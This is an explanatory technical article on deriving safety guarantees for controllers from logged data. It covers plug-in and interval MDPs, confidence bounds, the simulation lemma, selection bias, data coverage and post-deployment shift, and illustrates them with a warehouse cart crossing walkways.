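# Guarantees from Logged Data: Coverage of a New Controller and Changes in the Environment After Deployment

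## Why can a verified controller fail in the real system?

A controller is a rule that picks a machine's actions, such as when a cart brakes or how much power a plant feeds into the grid. Before engineers deploy a new controller, they usually want a figure for its risk, such as the probability of a collision during a shift. One way to get it is to build a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings and compute the probability in that model. Computer scientists call this probabilistic model checking or, more loosely, verification. Engineers often can't derive the model from first principles, so they estimate it from logs, which are records of how an older controller or a person did the same job.

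The computed probability is then correct for the estimated model, but it can be badly wrong for the real system. This can happen because the logs contain too few observations, because the new controller encounters situations the old one avoided, or because deploying it changes how the people and machines around it behave.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model for this work is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions and, for each state-action pair, a probability for every next state. A row is one state-action pair with its probabilities. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything about the past that matters.

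A policy picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a policy settles every choice in the MDP, leaving a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. Verifying a policy means computing a property of its chain. For safety, this is usually a reachability probability, which is the probability that a run enters a given set of states, here the unsafe ones, within a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or ever.

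The standard calculation, value iteration, starts by giving every unsafe state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. In each round, it replaces the value of each safe state with the average value of its next states, weighted by the probabilities in the row that the policy uses there. After k rounds, a state's value is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from it within k steps.

A policy's risk depends only on the rows for the state-action pairs it visits, so an error in any other row has no effect on that risk. The policy's occupancy is the probability that it visits each pair at each time step. Two policies in the same MDP can have very different occupancies.

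For example, a warehouse cart's route may cross several pedestrian walkways, and at each crossing the cart can wait or go. Either action leads to a collision, the unsafe state, or to safe passage to the next crossing. Two rows matter, one for waiting and one for going, and each has one unknown, the probability of a collision. If going causes a collision 1% of the time, then under the policy "always go" the occupancy of going is 1 at the first crossing, 0.99 at the second and about 0.83 at the twentieth, because 1% of the remaining runs end at each crossing.

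### From logs to a deployed controller

Model checking began with systems that people had already designed. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes a clear shift in recent years, above all in robotics, towards synthesis, in which software computes a controller from a formal description of what it should do. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports an early example with service robots in an office building and a care home. For navigation, the team solved an MDP estimated from logged journeys. Over four deployments, the robots ran for 104 days and covered 116 km.

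First, a logging policy, which may be old software or a human driver, acts while someone records each state, the action taken in it and the state that followed. Engineers then estimate probabilities from the counts: if the logs contain a state-action pair N times, and a certain next state followed n of those times, the estimated probability of that next state is n/N. The plug-in model is the MDP that treats these estimates as the true probabilities. In synthesis, an algorithm searches this model for a policy that does the job well and keeps the probability of an unsafe state low. Verification then computes that probability for the chosen policy. Finally, in deployment, the new controller replaces the logging policy.

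Synthesis makes errors in the model more dangerous because the search favours actions that look safe in the model, and an action can look safe merely because nothing went wrong the few times somebody tried it. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the plug-in model ignores the uncertainty in its estimates. Their formula for the model gives an action that nobody ever tried probability zero for every next state, including the unsafe ones.

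A verified controller can also fail because verification applies to a model, and the real system may not satisfy the assumptions that connect it to that model. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which holds for a model and the data behind it, from an operational guarantee, which holds for a real system in its real environment. The operational guarantee follows if the abstract guarantee holds and every assumption is true. One of the paper's examples, the assumption of "no distribution shift", requires observations during operation to follow the same distribution as the data used to build the model. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that authors rarely state them in a precise and testable form.

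### What the cart's logs support

Suppose the logs contain 10,000 crossings. The cart waited in 9,800 of them, and 10 of those ended in a collision. It went in the other 200, and none of those did. The plug-in model therefore assigns a collision risk of 10/9,800, or 0.102%, to waiting and zero to going. A search for the safest policy returns "always go", and verification confirms that this policy never causes a collision in this model over any horizon.

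Suppose the true risk of one go is 1%, about ten times the risk of a wait. The probability of 200 clean goes in a row is 0.99^200, or 13.4%. Roughly one in seven warehouses with this risk would produce the same clean record, and its engineers would deploy the more dangerous policy with a certificate of zero risk.

It is better to calculate how large the risk could be before such a record becomes implausible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. The upper limit u solves (1 − u)^n = α, where n is the number of patients, or here runs, and α is the accepted error probability, so u = 1 − α^(1/n). With 200 runs and α = 0.05, the 95% upper bound on the risk per run is 1.49%. If the risk were any higher, 200 clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time.

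Engineers can carry such limits into the model with an interval MDP, which gives an interval for each transition probability instead of a single value. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) treats the uncertainty as the move of an opponent, "nature", who may choose any probabilities inside the intervals as long as each row sums to one. Robust value iteration is the same backward calculation as above, except that in every row it uses the admissible probabilities that are worst for safety. For "always go", the worst choice is u ≈ 1.49% at each crossing. If V is the bound for k crossings, the bound for k + 1 crossings is u + (1 − u)V, which gives 2.95% after two crossings and 25.9% after twenty.

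| Policy and calculation | One crossing | 20 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Always go, plug-in model | 0% | 0% |
| Always go, 95% upper bound | 1.49% | 25.9% |
| Always go, true risk | 1% | 18.2% |
| Always wait, plug-in model | 0.102% | 2.0% |
| Always wait, 95% upper bound | 0.17% | 3.4% |

The interval analysis reverses the choice of policy. Waiting has ten recorded collisions and going has none, but waiting has a much lower upper bound on risk because 9,800 observations give a precise estimate. The bound for going is also somewhat too high in this example, at 25.9% when the true value is 18.2%. With only 200 observations, the engineers cannot distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 1.4%.

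The guarantee also depends on the statistical method used to turn counts into intervals. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares several methods and recommends two. One is the Clopper–Pearson interval, of which Carter and Woolson's formula is the one-sided case for zero events. Verification tools had mostly relied on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that does not depend on how close a frequency is to zero. For 200 clean goes and a two-sided 95% interval, the upper limit is 1.83% with Clopper–Pearson and 9.6% with Hoeffding. Over 20 crossings the Hoeffding figure grows to 87%, which is too high to be useful as a certificate.

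### What a confidence level promises

Statements of this kind are called PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the version for learning: with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. In verification, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the computed number is within ε of the true reachability probability, or is a conservative bound on it.

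The probability 1 − δ refers to the random draw of the data. If many warehouses with the same true risk each logged 200 runs and computed their own 95% upper bound, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above that risk. The engineers in one warehouse cannot tell whether their bound is one of the exceptions. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that even if a die shows the same face in a million rolls, there is still a minute chance that it is fair.

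A bound on a policy's risk requires the intervals for all the model rows it uses to hold at once. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to divide the permitted error δ equally among all transition probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true MDP then lies inside the interval MDP and the computed bounds hold for every policy, including one that an algorithm selects using the same data. The cart's engineers compare two policies on the same logs. If they assign half of the 5% error to each of the two collision probabilities, the limit for one go rises from 1.49% to 1.83%, and the bound for 20 crossings rises from 25.9% to 30.8%.

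### Three gaps between the computed number and the real risk

**The log may contain too few samples.** Frequencies in a finite log differ from the true probabilities by chance. The confidence level fully accounts for this difference if the engineers follow the rules of the calculation. One rule that is easy to break is that the analyst must fix the sample size beforehand. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) examine tools that have no fixed sample size, because they gather data, compute an interval, and gather more if the interval is too wide. They found that most earlier work of this kind used the full allowed error probability again at every repetition, which invalidates the proofs. Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all hold simultaneously, however long the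 sampling continues.

Some questions also can't be answered from any finite sample. If the cart keeps crossing the walkway forever, a collision is certain eventually when each crossing carries any fixed risk, however small, and impossible when the risk is zero. No number of collision-free crossings can distinguish a tiny risk from zero. Tools that give guarantees over an unlimited horizon therefore need knowledge from outside the data, such as which transitions are possible or a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities.

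**Poor coverage.** The cart's logs hold 10,000 crossings, but the bound for "always go" uses only 200 of them. Coverage is how well the data represent the state-action pairs that a given policy will visit. Theorists measure it with the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of a pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists poor coverage among the key challenges of learning from a fixed dataset. In systems with many states, the shortage grows with each step, because an unusual action leads to a state that the old policy seldom visited, where the estimates for the next action are even worse.

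The confidence level formally covers this gap if the engineers use intervals. Schnitzer and colleagues assign the interval from 0 to 1 to every transition of a pair that never appears in the logs. If the old cart had always waited, the bound on the risk of going would be 100%, which is correct but uninformative. The plug-in model gives no warning that the data are missing.

The protection disappears when the logging policy reacted to something that nobody recorded. In a variant of the example, a person stands on the walkway one time in five. Going causes a collision 5% of the time when the person is there and never when the walkway is empty, so "always go" has a 1% risk per crossing. But if the logs came from a human driver who went only when the walkway was empty, they would contain no collisions, and more data would push the upper bound towards zero. The interval is valid for the risk of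 going when that driver would have gone, not the risk of always going. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) gives a numerical case of this type, in which the probability that an action keeps the system safe is significantly lower than the logs suggest.

Each time engineers revise a controller, a safety threshold calibrated on runs of the current policy does not carry over directly to the next, because the new policy's runs follow a different distribution. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an allowance to the threshold for this difference.

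**Dynamics that change after deployment.** Both gaps so far concern a real system that keeps the transition probabilities that produced the logs. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish incomplete coverage, which leaves part of a fixed environment unknown, from shifts in the dynamics, rewards or task after data collection ends. Such a shift can come from outside the controller, as with a new floor layout, or from the controller itself. Researchers call the second kind a performative effect. For example, pedestrians who see that carts no longer wait may begin to walk differently.

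No confidence level covers this gap. The 95% refers to repeated draws of data from the old walkway. If the risk of a go rises to 2% after deployment, the true risk over 20 crossings is 33.2%, above both the 25.9% bound and the more careful 30.8%. A larger log from the old conditions would only narrow the interval around a value that no longer applies. Someone has to observe the system in its new conditions to find out whether the risk has changed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses fresh data from the new environment to test whether a verified interval MDP still describes the system there. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that runs alongside the deployed system, predicts each next state from the model and scores the prediction against what happens. The monitor gives an interval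 for how well the model has predicted so far, but it supports no claim about the future without further assumptions.

The second and third gaps can be hard to tell apart, because the distinction depends on which variables the state includes. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) gives an example from power grids. Operators check whether the grid would stay within its limits if a single component failed. To save computing time, they skip the full calculation for failures to which a fast approximate model gives a low danger score, using a cut-off set from past scores and outcomes. A learned controller can then drive the grid into a more stressed regime, where the same score corresponds to a higher probability of a violation. Someone who sees only the scores would conclude that the grid's behaviour had changed, while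 an engineer with the full electrical state might find the same physics at an operating point that the old controller seldom reached.

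## How far do estimation errors shift a safety bound?

A seemingly negligible error in one transition probability can dominate the result after many steps. For "always go", the plug-in model misses one percentage point of collision risk, which grows into a gap of 18 points over 20 crossings. A general bound on this growth lets engineers calculate how accurate the rows must be for a computed probability to be useful.

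### A bound for one fixed controller

The usual measure of error in a row is the L1 distance, which is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the true and the estimated probability. For going, the collision probability is off by 0.01 and so is the probability of safe passage, which makes an L1 distance of 0.02. Suppose the distance is at most e in every row. Then, for any fixed controller, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps differs between the true and the estimated model by at most

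1 − (1 − e/2)^H, which is itself at most He/2.

The sharper expression follows from an argument in Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), which is based on how much probability the two models share. This overlap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For going, it is 0.99 for safe passage plus 0 for a collision. In general, the overlap is 1 minus half the L1 distance, because each distribution has the same amount of probability outside the overlap, and these two amounts add up to the distance.

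Suppose the same controller runs in both models from the same starting state, so the overlap between their state distributions starts at 1. From each state, the two models' rows overlap by at least 1 − e/2, so each step preserves at least that fraction of the overlap. After H steps, the overlap is at least (1 − e/2)^H. For reachability, suppose also that a run that enters an unsafe state stays there. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is then the probability of being in one at step H. This probability can differ between the models by no more than the probability their distributions don't share, which is at most 1 − (1 − e/2)^H.

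The simpler expression, He/2, is the reachability version of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002. The usual proof works backwards through the run, adding the new error from each step's row to the error carried over from the steps after it. For reachability, each step adds at most e/2. Lobel and Parr point out that this allows every step to misplace another e/2 of the whole probability, including the part that earlier steps have already misplaced. If the run is long enough, the bound exceeds 1, even though two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

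| Steps H, with e = 0.02 | He/2 | 1 − (1 − e/2)^H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.87 |

By 100 steps the linear bound is vacuous, while the overlap bound still excludes the largest shifts. The two agree when errors are small, and both give about 1% with e = 0.0002 and H = 100. Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma is the best possible linear approximation to theirs near zero error.

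Kearns and Singh stated their lemma for the total reward of a policy, with a discount factor γ that multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a transition error of e shifts the total by at most γe/(2(1 − γ)²). With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.02, this bound is 99, when the largest possible total is 100. Lobel and Parr's version gives 49.7. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the error in the lemma grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The error in a reachability probability does not grow with this square, because a run can enter the unsafe set for the first time only once. A run that a transition error sends to the wrong state therefore adds at most 1 to the error in total, whereas with rewards it can add up to 1 at every remaining step.

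No better bound is possible if only e and H are known. Lobel and Parr prove this for rewards using two models with two states each. In one model each state leads only to itself, and in the other the good state leads to the bad one with probability e/2 per step. The cart example has the same structure. In the plug-in model the cart never leaves the safe state, but on the real walkway it has a collision with probability 0.01 at each crossing. Over 100 crossings the risks are 0 and 63%, which is the largest difference the bound permits.

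### Only errors on visited rows count

A bound with one e for all rows treats every row as if it were as bad as the worst. Luo and colleagues make this criticism of the simulation lemma: engineers can hardly achieve, or even check, a small maximum error over all state-action pairs. A fixed controller doesn't need it. Write e(s,a) for the L1 error in the row for action a in state s, and d_t(s,a) for the controller's occupancy of that pair at step t. The shift in the reachability probability is then at most

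½ Σ_t Σ_(s,a) d_t(s,a) · e(s,a), with t running over the H steps.

The bound comes from considering a run that follows the true model for its first t steps and the estimated model after that. Moving the switch one step later changes only the row for the pair visited at that step, so it changes the risk by at most half of that row's error. Averaging this limit over the pairs the controller may be visiting at that step gives one term of the sum. Moving the switch step by step from the start of the run to its end gives all the terms.

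In this form d_t is the occupancy in the real system, which the engineers don't know. The argument also works with the two models exchanged, so they can use the occupancy computed in the estimated model instead. For "always go" over 20 crossings, the real occupancy gives exactly 18.2%, while the estimated occupancy gives 20% because no run ends early in the plug-in model.

Suppose a controller waits at 18 crossings and goes at the two where a delay would be a serious problem. The row for going is wrong by 0.02 and the row for waiting by 0.001. Applying the larger error at all 20 crossings gives a bound of 18.2%. Weighting each row's error by the number of times the controller uses that row gives at most 2 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.0005, or 2.9%.

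An error also matters only to the extent that it shifts probability between next states with different risks. If a row has the wrong probabilities for the cart ending up on the left or the right of the lane, but both positions are equally safe from then on, the safety figure doesn't change. The factor ½e(s,a) can therefore be reduced by multiplying it by the difference between the highest and the lowest risk among the possible next states. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts observations badly but gives every policy its correct value.

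The reverse case is more dangerous. Dann and colleagues note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. Based on the weighted sum, one way to look for such a policy is to solve an MDP in which each visit to a row earns a reward equal to the error there. Dann and colleagues prove a version of this in which the reward is a learned estimate of the one-step error. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, training the simulator against such policies cut its prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

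For very small errors, engineers can also compute the sensitivity instead of bounding it. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (2013) defines a perturbation function, which gives the change in a reachability probability when a Markov chain's transition probabilities change slightly. For a cart that always waits, with a true risk near 0.1% per crossing, a small error in that risk produces an error about 19.6 times as large in the total risk over 20 crossings.

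All of these calculations need the estimation error in the rows that the new controller visits. The logs measure accuracy mainly where the logging policy went, so replacing the logging policy's occupancy with the new controller's makes the result depend on how well the data cover the rows the new controller visits.

### Runs without a time limit

For any e above zero, 1 − (1 − e/2)^H approaches 1 as H grows, so the bound is useless for the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. A better proof would not fix this, because that probability can jump when a transition probability changes by an arbitrarily small amount.

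Suppose that at each crossing the cart collides with probability p, finishes its shift with probability q, and otherwise carries on. The probability that it ever collides is p/(p + q). If q is 1%, raising p from zero to one in a million raises this probability from 0 to 0.01%. If q is zero, the same change raises it from 0 to 100%. A time limit removes the jump. With q at zero and p at one in a million, the probability of a collision is 0.1% within a thousand crossings and 63% within a million.

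Whether a long-run guarantee is possible can depend on which disturbances can occur rather than how often they do. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a system subject to random disturbances has a positive probability of staying safe forever only if there is a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can push it out of. Estimating how often disturbances occur doesn't determine whether such a set exists.

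*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) considers requirements on whole runs, such as "never enter an unsafe state" or "keep returning to the office". It notes that even unlimited simulated transitions are not enough to verify such a requirement without a known lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. The usual alternative to this bound is knowing which states can follow each state-action pair.

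Analysts usually use the system's design to determine which next states (successors) are possible. For instance, a fence between lane and walkway may rule out one kind of collision. They then give impossible transitions probability zero and use the data only for the rest. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, show that knowing the number of successors can be enough, because once the data contain that many different next states, all the successors have been identified.

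The list of known transitions also has to keep q, the probability that the shift ends, above zero. If the data allow q to be zero, the worst case for a cart with any collision risk is a shift that never ends. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) avoids this kind of problem by giving every transition on the known list a probability of at least 0.00001. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that robust value iteration can handle intervals that include zero when the property is plain reachability, but more complex temporal properties may depend on which transitions exist.

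When every non-zero probability is known to be at least p_min, engineers can instead rule out a transition by not seeing it in enough samples. If the transition exists, the chance of missing it in n samples is at most (1 − p_min)^n, a bound that *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses in its error calculation. Assuming that going causes a collision either never or at least 1% of the time, it takes 299 goes without a collision to bring this chance below 5%, so the cart's 200 are too few. With a p_min of one in 100,000, it takes about 300,000.

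Ashok and colleagues regard p_min as a relatively light assumption in many settings. Chemists typically have bounds on reaction rates, and if a model is written as a program, the smallest probability can be read from the code. Their algorithm often gave fairly precise results within minutes, whereas an earlier one with the same kind of guarantee needed more simulation steps than could be run in the age of the universe, even for some Markov chains with 12 states. But engineers have no comparable way to find p_min for a pedestrian's behavior. If they assume 1% and the true risk is 0.5%, a log of 299 attempts has a 22% chance of showing no collisions, and they would then certify zero risk for a cart that is certain to collide eventually. For a machine with working shifts or a limited service life, a bound with a time limit is safer because it needs neither assumption.

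### From counts to a worst-case bound

The formulas so far take the error e as given. To get a bound from data, engineers replace each estimated row with a confidence set, which contains the true row with a stated confidence. This set can be the intervals of an interval MDP or an L1 set, which contains every row within L1 distance r of the estimate. For k possible next states and n samples, Weissman's inequality gives r = √(2 ln((2^k − 2)/δ)/n), where δ is the permitted probability that the L1 set misses the true row.

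Robust value iteration then computes the bound. In each state, it uses the row in the confidence set that is worst for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) writes this as an operator that also takes the minimum over actions when the controller has not yet been chosen. A fixed controller does not require this minimum.

The cart example shows one step of the calculation. Suppose the log also records emergency stops, and that of the 200 times the cart went, 190 were clean passages, 10 ended with the cart stopped on the walkway and none ended in a collision. The previous iteration gave a risk bound of 20% for a cart stopped on the walkway and 5% for one that passed cleanly. Splitting a 5% error probability equally among the three outcomes gives Clopper–Pearson intervals of 0 to 2.4% for a collision, 2.0 to 10.0% for a stop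 and 90.0 to 98.0% for a clean passage.

We find the worst row in the intervals by giving every outcome its lower limit, then assigning the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcomes first, up to their upper limits. The collision gets its upper limit of 2.4%. The stop gets the remaining 7.6%, because clean passage must keep at least 90.0%. For the L1 set, we only need to move r/2 of probability from the safest outcome to the most dangerous one. Here r is 0.219, so 10.9% moves from clean passage to collision.

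| Row used for going | Collision | Stop | Clean passage | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 0% | 5.0% | 95.0% | 5.8% |
| Worst row in the intervals | 2.4% | 7.6% | 90.0% | 8.4% |
| Worst row in the L1 set | 10.9% | 5.0% | 84.1% | 16.1% |

The L1 set does badly because its radius is the same whether or not anyone has seen a collision. It can limit the total error better than separate intervals when a row has many next states of moderate probability, but it always allows the whole error to fall on the worst of them, so bounding the risk of a rare accident takes many samples. To keep the shift in risk over 100 crossings below one percentage point, e must be at most about 0.0002, and for a row with two outcomes an L1 set that small takes 184 million samples at 95% confidence. With the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, about 30,000 goes without a collision give the same assurance.

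After H rounds, the result is a valid bound for H steps. For an unlimited horizon, the iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping early would give a number that is too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a certificate that is easy to check. If each state is assigned a value between 0 and 1, and applying the robust operator once doesn't increase any of these values, then each value is an upper bound on the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state from that state.

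The worst case can also be too pessimistic, because it takes the worst value for each row separately. Suppose the engineers treat the cart's 20 crossings as different places, with 10 clean goes at each. If they divide the 5% error among the 20 rows, the upper limit on the risk at each crossing is 45%, and the bound for the whole route exceeds 99.99%. Pooling the same 200 goes gave a route bound of 25.9%. Pooling is justified only if the crossings share one risk, and the engineers have to defend that assumption about the warehouse.

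Schnitzer and colleagues extend the idea to rows that share causes without being identical. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels, and the chance of success at each position is a known mixture of the two unknown reliabilities. Every observed frequency narrows the possible range of these reliabilities, which also improves the estimates for positions the rover has never visited. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) similarly reduces the data needed for systems whose state has several components, by estimating how each component changes rather than how every combination does.

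*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways to estimate the probabilities in a learned model: a point estimate, intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, and intervals that start from a prior guess and narrow as observations arrive. All three approach the true probabilities with unlimited data, but only the Hoeffding intervals give a statistical guarantee from a finite number of samples.

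Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields built from plug-in estimates with shields built from confidence sets. A shield restricts a learning agent to choices that keep the risk below a threshold. They tested both kinds on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and a Pac-Man game. With small to moderate samples, agents using the plug-in shields earned high rewards but often missed the required safety level. Agents using the confidence-set shields met it but earned lower rewards when data were scarce, but in one Pac-Man variant, small samples made the confidence sets so wide that no shield met the requirement. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so the measured safety levels are rough. The researchers could also sample every state-action pair as often as they liked, which a fixed log doesn't allow.

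### Choosing the controller with the same data

Suppose a synthesis algorithm can choose among 50 actions, each with a true failure risk of 2%, and the log contains 100 trials of each. A given action has no logged failures with probability 0.98^100, or 13.3%. On average, between six and seven of the 50 actions have none, and the probability that at least one has none is 99.9%. The algorithm picks one of these, and its risk in the plug-in model is zero. The estimate for any action fixed in advance is unbiased, but the estimate for the chosen action is biased downward because the algorithm chose it for its low estimate.

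A confidence interval for a single action is valid if the action was fixed before anyone looked at the data, but not if the algorithm picked it for its low failure rate in those data. If 50 actions each have a true risk of 3.5% and are each tried 100 times, the probability that at least one shows no failures is 76%. The algorithm would choose such an action, and its 95% upper limit would be 2.95%, which is below the true risk. Checking the data repeatedly as they accumulate also invalidates the limit.

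In reinforcement learning, Dann and colleagues call the effect "simulator exploitation". The bias gets worse as the search covers more candidates and runs fewer trials per candidate.

**Confidence sets for all rows at once.** Dividing the permitted error among all rows, as in the comparison of the cart's two actions, gives a bound that holds however the algorithm made its choice. For the 50 actions, dividing the 5% error by 50 raises the limit for a clean record from 2.95% to 6.7%. The limit grows slowly with the number of actions and would be 10.9% for 5,000. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) lowers the limit a little by dividing the error only among transitions whose outcome is uncertain.

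Dividing over transitions rather than controllers helps most. A cart that can go or wait at each of 20 crossings has more than a million possible controllers but only 40 rows, one for each action at each crossing. The simulation lemma has the same advantage. If its error bound holds in every row and limits the shift in risk to B, the controller that looks safest in the model has a true risk at most 2B above the lowest achievable. The bound is 2B because the model may understate the chosen controller's risk by up to B and overstate the best controller's risk by up to B.

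**Held-out data.** The engineers can also choose the controller with one part of the data and compute the bound from the rest. An ordinary confidence limit is then valid because the test data played no part in the choice. If they hold out 50 of the 100 trials of each action, the chosen action shows no failures in its 50 test trials with probability 36%, and the limit is 5.8%. With about the same probability it shows one failure, and the limit is 9.1%. Holding out data is therefore no clear improvement in this example on the 6.7% limit that covers all actions.

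Holding out half the data can give a clearly worse bound for a model with rows. With n clean samples in each of the 40 rows, the simultaneous limit is about ln(40/0.05)/n, or 6.7/n. After the controller is chosen, only 20 rows matter, but half the samples are gone, and the limit rises to about 12/n. Held-out data do better when engineers can test the controller in complete runs, because they then estimate a single failure probability without dividing the error probability among rows or relying on an MDP. This also works for controllers in continuous spaces, where the rows can't be listed. If engineers try several controllers on the same test set and keep the best, selection bias returns unless they divide the error probability among the controllers.

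**Compression bounds.** *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) uses all the data both to design the controller and to test it. The method starts with an initial controller and an empty training set. It finds the data point on which the current controller violates the requirement most severely, moves that point into the training set, and redesigns the controller from the training set alone. It stops when the controller meets the requirement on every remaining point. If the training set is still small, the remaining points have served as a kind of test, although the algorithm also checked them when choosing which points to move.

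The theorem behind the method uses the size of the final training set to bound the probability of a violation in a new case. If the method picks ten of 500 data points, the bound is 4.3% at 95% confidence. The bound weakens as the controller needs more points, and there is no bound if it needs all 500. The design algorithm can be anything, including neural network training. Paccagnan and colleagues contrast this with bounds based on the complexity of the whole class of possible controllers, which are often too loose to use, and with PAC-Bayes bounds, which get looser the further a choice is from a distribution fixed in advance. In its common form, a PAC-Bayes bound would add 22 percentage points to the observed failure rate for a choice among 50 equally weighted actions with 100 data points, which is far too much when the risk in question is 2%.

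Pick-to-Learn requires independent data points from one fixed distribution, and each point must show how any candidate controller would have performed. A recorded disturbance, such as a gust of wind, meets the second requirement if engineers can simulate its effect on the machine. For the cart, a data point could be one pedestrian's recorded path, replayed against each candidate braking rule, provided the pedestrian would have walked the same way whichever rule the cart used. An ordinary log of states and actions doesn't meet this requirement, because it contains only the outcomes of the actions the old controller took.

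## When do logs cover a new controller?

To find out how accurate a learned model is on the state-action pairs that a new controller visits, engineers need to compare how often the controller and the logging policy visit each pair.

### The concentrability coefficient

Let μ(s,a) be the probability that an entry in the log records action a in state s, and let d_t(s,a) be the new controller's occupancy of that pair at step t. The controller's concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

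C = max d_t(s,a)/μ(s,a), over all steps t and all pairs (s,a).

In the cart's log, 200 of 10,000 entries record going, so μ is about 0.02 for that action. "Always go" has an occupancy of 1 for going at the first crossing, which gives a ratio of 50. The ratio falls to about 41 by the twentieth crossing because some runs have already ended in a collision. C is the largest ratio, 50. For "always wait", C is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Dividing the number of log entries by C gives a rough estimate of how many are relevant to the controller. For "always go", this is 10,000/50, or 200, which matches the number of entries that record going.

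The coefficient converts model error over the log into model error along the new controller's runs. This step is known as a change of measure. With e(s,a) for the L1 error in a row, we multiply and divide each term by μ(s,a):

Σ d_t(s,a) · e(s,a) = Σ μ(s,a) · [d_t(s,a)/μ(s,a)] · e(s,a) ≤ C · Σ μ(s,a) · e(s,a).

The left side is the average error at step t in the new controller's runs, and the sum on the right is the average error over the log. Substituting this into the occupancy-weighted bound shows that, for a horizon of H steps, the shift in risk is at most ½HC times the average error over the log.

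Suppose the row for going is wrong by 0.02 and the row for waiting is exact. The average error over the log is then 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Multiplying by 50 recovers the 0.02, and the bound for 20 crossings is 20%. If the row for waiting is also wrong, by 0.001, the average over the log rises to 0.00138 and the bound to 69%, even though "always go" never waits. The bound is this loose because it multiplies every error in the log by C, the worst ratio.

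Theorists usually average the squared error instead. The average error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error, so the error at step t is at most √(C × mean squared error over the log). In the same example, this lowers the bound from 69% to 21%, because squaring shrinks the small error in the waiting row.

Squared errors also show why the amount of data needed grows in proportion to C. In a log of n entries, a row receives about n·μ(s,a) samples. If the row has two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, its expected squared error is 4p(1 − p) divided by that number of samples. The row has weight μ(s,a) in the average, so μ cancels and the row contributes 4p(1 − p)/n, however common it is. The error along the new controller's runs is therefore at most proportional to √(C/n), so doubling C doubles the data needed for the same bound.

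### What an infinite coefficient means

If the old cart always waited, μ is zero for going and C is infinite for "always go". *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) states the usual convention that a positive number divided by zero counts as infinite and zero divided by zero as zero. A pair that neither policy visits therefore does not increase C.

If the coefficient is infinite, the log can't be used to answer some question about the new controller. For example, a warehouse's records of waiting would be the same whether going is perfectly safe or always ends in a collision. Steier notes that consistent policy improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

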